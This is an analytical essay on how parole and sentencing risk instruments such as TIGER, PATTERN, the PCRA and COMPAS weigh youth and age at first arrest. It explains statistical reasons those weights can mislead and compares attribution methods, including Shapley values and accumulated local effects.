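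EPIC concluded that the LS/CMI probably overstates the risk of juvenile lifers. That seems plausible, but EPIC inferred it from how the tool works and from research on ageing. Testing it would require comparing the scores of released juvenile lifers with their later arrests. Applicants would also struggle to argue the point themselves, since EPIC says they receive only a heavily redacted scoresheet.

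### TIGER

Parole boards in most states can disregard a risk score, but Louisiana no longer allows this for many prisoners. Its instrument, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), came out of a 2014 federal initiative to reduce prison populations. State officials and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica and Verite News in 2025 that the purpose was to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them counselling, therapy and job training.

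Parole officials began using TIGER scores in 2018 as one consideration among several. In 2024 the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year, and required most people already in prison to have a low-risk score before they could see the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, though some of them were already ineligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude people from parole.

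Most of the known items concern the person's past crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. None concerns rehabilitation in prison. The state has not published the points, so outsiders cannot tell how much an early first arrest adds or whether current age offsets it. Calvin Alexander's case suggests that old age alone does not ensure a low-risk rating. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when the state cancelled his parole hearing because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He had violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction, and earlier violations weigh heavily in the score.

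Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021, before the law changed, when the board could release someone with a moderate score. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His success doesn't show that the score was inaccurate, since many people with a moderate rating will never reoffend.

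TIGER doesn't always count against people who have been in prison for a very long time. LSU reported in 2021 that Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low TIGER score. LSU also said its researchers were building separate models for men and women and testing them with ten-fold cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly fit a model to nine-tenths of the data and test it on the rest. This is a sound way to check whether a model predicts reliably, but a legislature can't use it to decide whether an early arrest should bar someone from a hearing 40 years later.

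The law's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, said he wanted to stop unrealistic petitions from crowding out the most deserving prisoners. But the board heard 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016, according to its own reports. Average monthly paroles then dropped from 32 in 2023 to six after the law took effect. The score rule can't explain all of that drop, because the same package required a unanimous vote and, as ProPublica later reported, three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one.

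The state also releases many of the prisoners it bars from going before the parole board. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a new effort to review prisoners whose scores make them ineligible for parole but who will soon leave under mandatory good-time rules. The board can't change their release dates, but it can consider special conditions of supervision. According to ProPublica, the board did not have to apply the low-score requirement when it held hearings in August 2025 to parole people for deportation.

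A parole board that must give weight to growth can do so only if it holds a hearing. If a childhood arrest raises a Louisiana prisoner's risk score from low to moderate, he never gets a hearing where he could present evidence of his growth.

### The age-crime curve

The designers of these instruments have good evidence that age predicts offending. In most populations that criminologists have studied, offending rises through adolescence, peaks in the late teens or early twenties, and then declines, a pattern called the age-crime curve. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Effects of Aging on Recidivism Among Federal Offenders* (2017) reports that 67.6 per cent of people released before 21 were re-arrested within eight years, compared with 13.4 per cent of those released at 65 or older. Older people were also re-arrested less often than younger people who had served similar sentences. But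 rates also varied widely by education. Among people released before 30, 74.4 per cent of those who had not finished high school were re-arrested, compared with 27.0 per cent of college graduates.

An instrument that ignored age would tend to underestimate risk for many young people and overestimate it for many old people. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) addressed the overestimates in two widely used scales, Static-99 and Static-2002. Developers usually build such scales from samples with an average age well under 50, so the scales tend to overestimate reoffending among older people. In data on 8,390 sex offenders from 24 samples, age improved prediction beyond the existing items, and the researchers gave both scales new age weights.

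The curve justifies points for current age, but not permanent points for an early start. A 60-year-old who was first arrested at 16 is on the low part of the curve like any other 60-year-old. Permanent points, like New York's factor 8, need evidence from comparing early and late starters who are now the same age and have otherwise similar records.

PATTERN's history gives a rough idea of how much such an item adds to accuracy. Early versions included age at first arrest or conviction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) announced the removal of this item and another on voluntary surrender, because both might be associated with bias, especially racial bias. Dropping them reduced the tool's predictive accuracy by about one per cent, which the department and its independent review committee considered acceptable. An agency can therefore drop a permanent youth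 penalty without making its instrument much less accurate. This doesn't prove that early arrest is irrelevant, since criminal history and the remaining items may carry much of the same information.

### Does the penalty match the risk?

Even a well-founded age item can carry too much or too little weight. In *Age, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2017), John Monahan, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp tested for this in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), studying 7,350 federal offenders with an average age of 35. Federal probation officers use the PCRA to plan supervision, and it plays no part in sentencing. Youth adds at most 2 of its 18 points.

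The PCRA ranked people about equally well in all three age groups studied (25 or younger, 26 to 40, and 41 or older), with an AUC of at least 0.70 in each. But within the same risk category, older people went on to have fewer arrests than younger people. The PCRA therefore overestimated reoffending among the old and underestimated it among the young, even though it already counted youth as a risk factor.

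Monahan and colleagues suggested using more age bands, giving age more weight, or interpreting scores differently at different ages. They acknowledged that any correction that helps older people would also make younger people look riskier and could lead to harsher sanctions for them. On this evidence, making the PCRA more accurate would increase the youth penalty rather than remove it. Someone imprisoned since adolescence would benefit from the correction if he came up for release at 60, but not at 25.

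PATTERN has six age bands and gives age far more weight than the PCRA does, but it is hard to tell whether that weight is right. The National Institute of Justice tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year and found AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 for scores from the last assessment before release. Among men, 9.6 per cent of those at minimum risk on the general score reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4 per cent at low, 58.9 per cent at medium and 77.5 per cent at high. Its review breaks accuracy down by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, so it can't show whether a "medium" 24-year-old and a "medium" 55-year-old are equally likely to reoffend.

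The review measures how much of the change in scores comes from ageing. Between their first and last assessments, men's general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points, of which 2.4 points (32 per cent) came from the age item. The age item accounted for 46.7 per cent of the drop in men's violence scores. For women, it accounted for 16.9 per cent of the drop in general scores and 7.1 per cent of the drop in violence scores. People whose risk level fell reoffended less than people whose level stayed the same, but the review doesn't separate those whose level fell because they aged from those whose level fell because they completed programmes or stayed out of trouble.

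Current age also differs by race, even though the department removed age at first arrest partly to avoid a racial pattern. At the last assessment, 14.6 per cent of Hispanic men and 7.9 per cent of Black men were under 26, compared with 3.2 per cent of white men. The general score overpredicted reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The review doesn't report whether, or how much, the age item contributed to this.

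The people in the 2019 sample left prison before PATTERN was in use, so researchers calculated their scores from old records. The next review was to cover the first people whom staff had scored before release, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page listed no such review in January 2026. The 2019 sample also leaves out 2,424 people without an initial assessment under current rules, most of whom had entered federal custody before September 2006. The data can therefore include few people who entered federal prison as adolescents and stayed until middle age.

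## How a youth factor comes to count the wrong way

Even a competently fitted instrument can include a youth-linked item that works against the rationale, or only seems to. This can happen in at least six ways. Some are errors that better data would fix, some are choices that an agency should have to defend, and some are artefacts of how the formula is described.

### Predicting arrests when the rule is about blame

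The data behind a risk instrument usually record new arrests. They don't record blame, so no weight in the instrument can represent it. Suppose a court convicts two 17-year-olds of the same murder, one who planned it and fired the gun and one who drove the car. If their ages and records match, an instrument like S gives them the same score. Adding more cases will not change this, because nobody can tell from later arrests whether the driver deserves less punishment than the gunman.

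The example is realistic. Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli, in *Resentencing of Juvenile Lifers* (2020), studied 269 people whom Philadelphia had resentenced after the Supreme Court struck down mandatory life without parole for juveniles. About 38 per cent had convictions for second-degree murder. In Pennsylvania, that offence covers anyone who takes part in a felony that leads to a death, including a getaway driver who never entered the shop.

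Youth is one of several factors with this problem. Stevenson and Slobogin point out that substance abuse, unemployment, lack of education and a bad neighbourhood can all raise a risk estimate, though a judge might see each as a reason for less blame. Criminal history is different, because repeated offending usually suggests both more risk and more blame. A score that depends mostly on past convictions will therefore agree fairly well with a judgment of blame, even though nobody designed it to, while a score that depends mostly on age will not.

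Fitting a model to re-arrest is a reasonable choice for an instrument that only claims to predict re-arrest. A board makes a mistake if it treats the score as a complete answer to how it should weigh youth. Building leniency into the score would not help much. If an agency took 10 points off S for every crime committed before 18, the total would no longer track the chance of re-arrest, and it would not be a clear measure of blame either. A board can apply the same leniency separately, without changing the forecast.

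### Weights from a different population

A risk score's weights reflect the people in the developer's data. In a sample of ordinary prison releases, a man of 51 who was first arrested at 16 has probably spent much of the time since then free, and may have been arrested many times. A juvenile lifer with the same two ages may have committed one crime and then spent 35 years in prison; 49 per cent of the Philadelphia group were first-time offenders. Age at first arrest adds the same points to both men's scores, but it is much weaker evidence about the second man.

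In the invented instrument S, a man whose only arrest was at 16, for murder, scores 46 at age 51. A 41-year-old with one violent conviction and a first arrest at 36 also scores 46. The first man's earlier arrest offsets his being ten years older. Whether it should depends on how people like him behave after release, and the developer's sample may have included none of them.

Philadelphia provides some evidence on this. By December 2019, 174 of the 269 had left prison, at an average age of 51. Police had re-arrested six of them, or 3.5 per cent. Courts dismissed four of those cases and convicted two people, one of contempt and one of robbery, a reconviction rate of about 1.1 per cent. The other 168 had been living in the community for an average of 21 months. Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli compare the re-arrest rate with a national estimate of 30 per cent within two years for people convicted of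 homicide.

That comparison probably makes the difference look bigger than it is. The national figure covers people of all ages, while the youngest person in the Philadelphia group was 35 at release. Many of the 174 had also been free for less than two years. They were not a random sample of juvenile lifers either. Across Pennsylvania, about 71 per cent of those who had become eligible for parole after resentencing had been released, and the rest might have done worse. With only 174 people, a true re-arrest rate between about 1.6 and 7.3 per cent would fit the data.

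But longer studies have found similar rates. The Fines and Fees Justice Center cites a recidivism rate of 4.2 per cent from a five-year follow-up of the Philadelphia group. *Life after life*, by Sbeglia, Simmons and colleagues, found a rate of 5.2 per cent among former juvenile lifers, mostly for nonviolent offences. Nelson's *Recidivism Outcomes for Early Release* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania study in which 15 of 287 people had been charged with a new offence after nearly five years. That is also 5.2 per cent, so it may be the same study. Nelson also reports that in Washington State, one of 71 people released for at least three years had a new felony conviction.

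These figures offer a benchmark for risk instruments, but they do not include risk scores, so they cannot show that a particular instrument overestimates the risk of juvenile lifers. Even among the men whom PATTERN puts in its minimum category, 9.6 per cent reoffended within three years. Although the definitions and prison systems differ, a tool that rated most juvenile lifers "medium" would be hard to reconcile with these results.

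The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) is the leading case on whether an agency must show that a tool works for the people it scores, or those people must show that it doesn't. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He objected to five psychological and actuarial tools, including Static-99, because their developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible.

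Ewert's expert witness testified that the tools were probably biased to some degree when staff applied them to Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was slight or severe. The Federal Court of Appeal found this insufficient because it required proof that the tools produced false results or were likely to. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It held that the prison service had breached its duty by continuing to use the tools without researching the concern, even though it had known about the concern since 2000 and research was feasible.

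The ruling had limits. Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Two of the nine judges would have rejected his whole case because they read the statute as requiring accurate records of facts and test scores, not valid tests. The majority also relied on a provision directing the prison service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people in particular. A juvenile lifer in an American state would need a comparable statute to make the same argument.

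Applying weights outside the population they were derived from relies on an untested assumption that they fit the new group. If they don't fit, applying them is an error. Under *Ewert*, an agency can be at fault even before anyone knows whether the weights fit, if it had good reason to check and never did.

### Three ages tied together

A person's current age A is his age at first arrest F plus the number of years since then, T:

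A = F + T

Because of this, the invented instrument can be written in more than one way. Replacing A with F + T gives

S = 100 − A − 0.5F + 5P = 100 − 1.5F − T + 5P

Each person gets the same score from both versions, but the weight on age at first arrest is −0.5 in one and −1.5 in the other. The −0.5 is the change in score for each additional year of age at first arrest among people of the same current age. The weight is −1.5 when the comparison is among people whose first arrests were equally long ago, because a person first arrested younger is then also younger today and scores higher for that reason too.

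Here the two versions at least agree on the direction. This changes if a developer replaces −0.5F with +0.5F. Call the new score R:

R = 100 − A + 0.5F + 5P = 100 − 0.5F − T + 5P

The weight on F is now positive in one version and negative in the other. The table shows what happens to a man with one violent conviction if his first arrest came a year earlier.

| | Age now (A) | First arrest (F) | Years since (T) | R |
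|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 17 | 23 | 73.5 |
| Earlier arrest, same age now | 40 | 16 | 24 | 73.0 |
| Earlier arrest, same years since | 39 | 16 | 23 | 74.0 |

A younger first arrest lowers or raises the score by half a point, depending on what stays fixed. F cannot change unless A or T also changes.

At a parole hearing the difference can be large. Suppose two men have each served 25 years for the crime that led to their first arrest, one from the age of 17 and the other from 35. They are now 42 and 60, and their R scores are 71.5 and 62.5. The man who offended at 17 scores 9 points worse, so his lawyer could fairly say that the instrument punishes him for having been young. The developer could fairly reply that it treats an early first arrest as a mitigating factor, because at 60 the same man will score 53.5, 9 points better than the other man did at that age.

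The weights are even less informative if a formula includes all three quantities. Since A − F − T is always zero, anyone can add or subtract any multiple of it without changing a single score. Subtracting it once from the original instrument gives

S = 100 − 2A + 0.5F + T + 5P

This is the same S that penalizes early arrests, now written with a positive weight on F. It still gives 56.5 for the man who is 40 and was first arrested at 17. A regression on all three quantities could not distinguish between these versions, because they all fit the data equally well.

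Rudin and colleagues use this relationship to study COMPAS, whose published violence formula contains both ages. For someone arrested for the first time, the two ages are the same. If the formula is right, the lowest scores at each age should fall along a line whose slope is the sum of the two age weights. In S, that slope would be 1.5 points a year, although the weight on current age is only 1.

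The sign changes only because the score is described differently; the score itself stays the same. The rationale for considering youth should determine which comparison matters. If a rule tells the board to count a man's youth at the time of the crime in his favour, the most natural comparison is with someone of the same age today who offended at an older age. Comparing him with someone older today would also include the penalty for being younger now, which a different rule may govern. However, hearing dates usually depend on time served, so board members may more often see pairs like the 42-year-old and the 60-year-old.

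### Inputs that correct other inputs

An item can get a large weight even though it predicts nothing by itself. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two sensors on a person's head. One records the brain signal the researcher wants plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's, even though it contains no information about the brain. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it helps a model by cancelling noise in another input.

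A juvenile record could work the same way. Suppose an instrument counts all of a person's past arrests, and a separate item counts juvenile arrests for minor offenses like curfew violations. If these minor arrests don't predict later offending but all other arrests do, they add noise to the total, and a regression will remove it by giving the separate item a weight of −1 for each +1 on the total. A man with five arrests, three of them for breaking curfew, then gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, the same as a man with two arrests, neither for breaking curfew.

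One more curfew arrest adds a point through the arrest total and takes a point off through the separate item for juvenile arrests, so the man's score doesn't change. The negative weight on juvenile arrests therefore doesn't reward them or show that the developer had decided to be lenient towards the young, though someone reading the scoring form might conclude either. But the negative weight can still do harm. If a court sealed the man's juvenile record and an agency deleted the three arrests from the separate item but left them in the total, his score would rise from 2 to 5.

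Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a formula for the weight. Suppose only the first of two inputs carries any signal. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs, and let c be the correlation between the noise in one and the noise in the other. In the best linear rule, the weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy

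w₂ = −c(s₁/s₂)w₁

The suppressor gets the opposite sign from the useful input if the noise in the two inputs moves together, and the same sign if it moves in opposite directions. The suppressor can also get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, c is about −0.77 and s₁/s₂ is about 2.6, so the uninformative input gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.04, but including it raises the correlation between the prediction and the outcome from 0.83 to 0.92.

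Age at first arrest is unlikely to be a pure suppressor, because early starters tend to reoffend more. But its weight could still change sign once other items are in the model. For example, if two 40-year-old men have six convictions each, and one was first arrested at 16 and the other at 34, the first has averaged one conviction every four years and the second one a year. If a recent, rapid run of convictions predicts more re-arrests than the same number spread over a lifetime, a regression that includes current age and number of convictions may give a later first arrest more points. This would produce a term like the +0.5F in R, even if early starters in the same data had more re-arrests overall.

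Haufe and colleagues argue that people should not interpret such weights directly. They propose converting the weights into an "activation pattern", which shows how each input varies with the model's output across the whole dataset, and interpreting that instead. In their second example, the pattern correctly gives the uninformative input a value of zero. But the pattern describes the data, and an auditor also needs to know how one person's score changes when one entry on the form changes. The weight is the right number for that, as the sealed record shows.

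Correlated inputs can also mislead an auditor who sees only some of them. Rudin and colleagues warn that reconstructions of COMPAS can get the effect of age wrong because age may be correlated with questionnaire answers missing from the public data. Suppose an analyst knows everyone's score S, current age and age at first arrest, but not their violent convictions. If men in the sample average one more violent conviction for every ten extra years of current age, with age at first arrest held constant, S will seem to fall by only half a point a year, because the conviction adds 5 points while ten years of ageing remove 10. If they average one more for every four years, S will seem to rise by a quarter of a point a year, and the analyst will report that the instrument favours the young.

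A suppressor's weight is usually sound, since it improves the predictions, and the mistake is in how people interpret it. But when two items are nearly copies of each other, such as age at first arrest and age at first conviction, a weight's sign can change by chance from one sample to the next. A developer should then drop one of the items or combine them.

### Past treatment that hides risk

A famous case of a reversed factor comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

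The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But the project was meant to decide who should get hospital care. Hospitals using a model that rated people with asthma as low risk would have sent them home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

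The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team used logistic regression anyway. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see that weight and set it to zero or make it positive. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and there were ways to fix that too. The team's main concern was that the networks might contain other patterns of this kind that nobody would find.

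Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of these patients. It again scored asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also got earlier and more aggressive care.

The released juvenile lifers in Philadelphia resemble the patients with asthma in some ways. They spent decades in prison, about 90 per cent took part in rehabilitation programmes, and officials examined their cases before releasing them. A model fitted to people like them and to ordinary releases might well associate having committed murder at 16 with a lower risk of re-arrest. That could be a good prediction for a 51-year-old whom a parole board has already approved, but it would be a very bad reason to release a 17-year-old the year after a murder.

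If juvenile detention makes some people more likely to offend, part of the weight a risk score gives to an early first arrest reflects the effects of detention. Those people would then get higher scores partly because of how the state treated them. An ordinary validation study would not reveal this, because early arrest would predict re-arrest equally well whether or not detention contributed.

Whether such a weight is an error depends on how the score is used. Caruana (2022) says in the slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen under the usual care, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on that care. Similarly, an agency forecasting how many parolees will return to prison can use the pattern as it is. A board deciding whom to release is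 choosing the treatment, like the doctor, so it needs to know what would happen under each option.

A weight is easy to repair by hand in a simple sum like S. Setting the weight on F to zero removes its direct effect without changing the other weights. Deleting F and refitting the model is less reliable, because refitting may shift part of F's weight to other items linked to youth, such as a juvenile record.

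### Arrests that reflect policing

Most instruments predict re-arrest because nobody can observe reoffending directly. In the simplest case, the chance that someone commits a new crime and police arrest him for it is

chance of arrest = chance of offending × chance of arrest after offending

Suppose that 40 per cent of both the young and the older people in a sample reoffend, but police catch half of the young offenders and only a quarter of the older ones. The re-arrest rates will be 20 and 10 per cent. A developer who uses re-arrest as the outcome will find that youth doubles the risk, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calls this kind of gap "target variable bias".

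Research on the problem has mostly concerned race. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate how often crimes lead to arrest in different groups, and argues that tests based on arrests alone can make an instrument look less biased than it is. Restricting the outcome to violent crime doesn't solve this problem. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrests for violent crimes were not a random sample of all violent crimes committed, and warned that a crude correction could make racial disparities worse. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compared otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data and found a gap in recorded recidivism of between 12 and 19 per cent, depending on the method. It treats biased arrests as the likely but unproven cause.

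There are reasons to suspect that police are more likely to arrest a young offender than an older one for the same conduct, though nothing above shows this. Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli cite research showing that most adolescent offending happens in groups, and a robbery by three people can lead to three arrests. In addition, some conduct is an offence only for young people. The Broward County data on COMPAS include a category of "other" juvenile arrests, which Stevenson and Slobogin think probably consists of things like curfew violations. A man whose first arrest was for being out late at 15 has a lower age at first arrest than a man who did the same thing at 19, when it was legal.

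Policing probably does not explain the whole link between age and re-arrest. In the Sentencing Commission's study of federal offenders, the youngest group's re-arrest rate was about five times the oldest group's. Policing alone could produce that difference only if young offenders were at least five times as likely to be re-arrested as equally active older ones. A smaller policing effect could still matter for an instrument with narrow risk bands, where a few points determine the label.

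If police watch young people more closely, a 20-year-old faces that attention after release, so his high score may accurately predict re-arrest even if it overstates how much crime he will commit. A juvenile lifer who is now 51 no longer faces that attention, but his age at first arrest still reflects how police treated teenagers 35 years ago.

Age differences in how often offenders get caught do not make a score wrong if an agency presents it as the chance of re-arrest. But to present the same score as the chance of committing another crime, the agency needs arrest data and an estimate of how often offenders of each age get caught.

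## Attribution methods and what each one measures

An auditor who suspects that an item works against its rationale has to measure how the item affects the score. Different methods of doing this can give different numbers, and even opposite signs, for the same item in the same instrument, often because they measure different things.

The invented instrument S = 100 − A − 0.5F + 5P is simple enough to try all the attribution methods on. Some methods need a sample of people as well as a formula. Suppose the people in the sample are 35 years old on average, were first arrested at 25 on average, and have an average of two prior violent convictions, with standard deviations of 10 years, 8 years and 2 convictions. The two ages have a correlation of 0.5, since someone first arrested late must be fairly old by now, and neither is related to the number of convictions.

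### Weights and points

The simplest attribution is an item's weight, which is the change in score when that item rises by one unit and the other items stay the same. An auditor needs only the formula to find it. In PATTERN, the published points for each age band give the same kind of information.

A weight shows the direction of an item's effect well, but its size is a poor measure of the item's influence because it depends on the units. If the form recorded age at first arrest in months instead of years, the weight would shrink from −0.5 to about −0.04 without changing anyone's score. Multiplying each weight by the item's standard deviation makes the sizes more comparable: 10 points for current age, 4 for age at first arrest and 10 for violent convictions.

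The auditor also has to say which items stay fixed, because changing current age, age at first arrest or the years between them changes at least one of the other two. The auditor can't use this method if the developer keeps the weights secret, as with COMPAS.

### Shares of variance

An auditor can use the scores and items of many people, instead of the formula, to calculate what percentage of the spread in scores goes with each item. These percentages explain why scores differ within that population.

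In the invented sample, the variance of S is 256. Current age accounts for 100 of that, age at first arrest for 16 and convictions for 100. The remaining 40 comes from the correlation between the two ages and doesn't belong to either alone. A regression on age at first arrest alone would explain 32 per cent of the variance, because that item also carries information about current age. Adding it to a regression that already includes the other two items would explain only another 5 per cent.

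Statisticians have long dealt with this by averaging over every order in which the items could enter the regression. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to Kruskal (1987) and Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001). Here the averaging gives 43 per cent to current age, 18 per cent to age at first arrest and 39 per cent to convictions.

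Variance shares have two weaknesses for auditing how risk scores use youth. They have no sign, so an item can have a large share whether it raises or lowers young people's scores. They also depend on the sample. Among juvenile lifers, age at first arrest hardly varies, so its share would be close to zero even though it raises all their scores.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much an instrument's accuracy depends on an item. The auditor needs the instrument, a sample of people and a record of who was re-arrested. She calculates the accuracy of the scores, shuffles one item's values at random among the people in the sample, rescores everyone and calculates the accuracy again. If shuffling age at first arrest lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.68, the item's importance is 0.02.

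This number also has no sign, so a factor that predicts re-arrest well will have a high importance whether it follows its rationale or is reversed.

Shuffling also creates impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old first arrested at 45. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Hooker and Mentch showing that the results can then depend heavily on how a model extrapolates beyond its training data. This extrapolation is predictable for a plain sum such as S, but may be close to arbitrary for a more flexible model.

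An auditor can avoid creating impossible people by shuffling the item's values only among similar people, such as those of the same current age. But this changes the question to how much the item adds once current age is known. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that the two kinds of importance often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) also stresses that importance measures have different interpretations and that choosing the right one still takes expert knowledge.

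Removing an item and refitting the model measures how much accuracy the item adds beyond what the remaining items provide. PATTERN lost little accuracy when the Justice Department dropped age at first arrest and another item, but the old version may have relied on them much more than the small loss suggests, since the refitted model could use other parts of the criminal record in their place.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

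A curve can show whether an item pushes the score in the same direction across its whole range. The best known type is the partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for age at first arrest, the auditor sets everyone's first arrest to 15, leaves the rest of their files alone and averages the scores. She then does the same for 16, 17 and so on. For m people and a model f, the height of the curve at age z is

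PD(z) = (1/m) × the sum of f(z, other items of person i) over all m people

For S, this is a straight line that falls by half a point a year, which matches the weight.

The problem again comes from cases that could not exist, here people first arrested at an age older than their current age. Suppose a developer replaces S with a flexible model that gives every real person the same score as before. The training data contained no impossible cases to constrain the model's output, and its scores for them happen to be 30 points higher than S would give. Suppose also that nobody in the sample is under 20 and two-thirds are under 40. With first arrest set to 20, the average score is 65. With first arrest set to 40, the average under S would be 55, but the extra 30 points for two-thirds of the sample raise it to 75. The plot would seem to show that the model gives lower scores to people who were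 first arrested young, when it gives them higher scores in every case that could exist.

A marginal plot avoids this by averaging the scores of people who were actually first arrested at each age, but those people also differ in other ways. In the invented sample, people first arrested a year later are also 0.625 years older on average, so the marginal plot for S falls by 1.125 points a year, more than twice the weight on age at first arrest. The variant R = 100 − A + 0.5F + 5P gives more points for a later first arrest, but its marginal plot still falls by 0.125 points a year, so the slope has the opposite sign from the weight.

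Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to avoid both problems. The auditor divides the range of ages at first arrest into short intervals. For the people in one interval, say 16 to 18, she scores each file with the first arrest at 18, subtracts the score with it at 16, and averages the differences. Adding up the averages from the youngest interval to the oldest gives the curve. In the limit of very short intervals, this is

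ALE(z) = ∫ E[∂f/∂F | F = u] du − constant

with the integral running from the lowest age in the data to z. The constant only moves the curve up or down so that its average is zero. Because each person's first arrest moves by a year or two at most, few of the edited files are impossible. And because the auditor compares each person with a slightly different version of the same person, differences in current age drop out. The curve falls by 0.5 a year for S and rises by 0.5 a year for R, as it should.

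All of these curves are averages, so they can hide opposite effects on different people. If a later first arrest lowered the scores of half the sample and raised the scores of the other half by the same amount, a partial dependence plot would be flat. Individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate curve for each person, would show the split.

### Counterfactual edits

An auditor can use a counterfactual edit even when the formula is secret, because it requires only one person's file and a way to score it before and after the edit. For example, changing the first applicant's age at first arrest from 17 to 35 measures only how that person's score changes when the rest of the file stays the same.

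The rest of the file can't always stay the same. If the applicant's one violent conviction dates from when he was 20, he can't have been first arrested at 35. The auditor can keep the conviction to measure how the formula handles the age entry, or remove it to measure the difference between two realistic lives. For S, the first edit lowers the score by 9 points and the second by 14.

A single edit can also miss an effect or exaggerate it. Under PATTERN, changing a man's age from 24 to 25 doesn't change his score, but changing it from 25 to 26 lowers his score. Someone who tested only the first change would conclude that age didn't matter.

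Researchers also use "counterfactual explanation" for a related method, proposed by Wachter and colleagues in 2017, that starts from the desired outcome and searches for a change that would produce it. For example, if a board wanted a score of 50 or less, the first applicant could reach it by having been first arrested at 30 or by being seven years older. Only the second is useful advice for him, because he can wait but can't change when police first arrested him. Later work therefore restricts the search to things a person can change. An auditor has no reason to restrict it, because she wants to know how the instrument treats facts, including those nobody can change.

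### Shapley values

Shapley values explain why a person scored above or below some baseline by dividing the difference among all the items in his file. Lloyd Shapley invented the method in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it popular in machine learning under the name SHAP.

Imagine starting with a person about whom nothing is known, and then filling in the items of the file one at a time. Each time, the expected score changes. How much it changes when a given item goes in may depend on which items are already there, so the method averages over every possible order. For n items, the Shapley value of item i is

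φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ]

The sum runs over every set K of items that doesn't include i, and |K| is the number of items in K. The function v(K) gives the expected score when only the items in K are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the items in K come before i. With three items, this share is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways i can come second, and 1/3 when i comes last.

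For a plain sum of unrelated inputs, the order makes no difference. As Kumar and colleagues show, the formula then reduces to

φᵢ = weight × (value − average)

For the first applicant, who is 40 and has one violent conviction, the contributions are:

| Item | Weight × (value − average) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 100 − 35 − 12.5 + 10 | 62.5 |
| Current age | −1 × (40 − 35) | −5 |
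| Age at first arrest | −0.5 × (17 − 25) | +4 |
| Prior violent convictions | 5 × (1 − 2) | −5 |
| Score S | | 56.5 |

He scores 6 points below average because he is older than average and has fewer convictions. His early first arrest raises his score by 4 points. The contributions always add up to the difference from the baseline, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

Shapley values are harder to interpret when items interact. Suppose an instrument adds 12 points for anyone who is under 25 and was first arrested before 18, and compare a 24-year-old first arrested at 17 with a 30-year-old first arrested at 20. Neither fact adds points without the other, so the Shapley value gives 6 points to each. But changing either one alone to the 30-year-old's value would remove all 12 points, so an auditor who reported that the early arrest adds 6 points would understate the effect of removing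 it.

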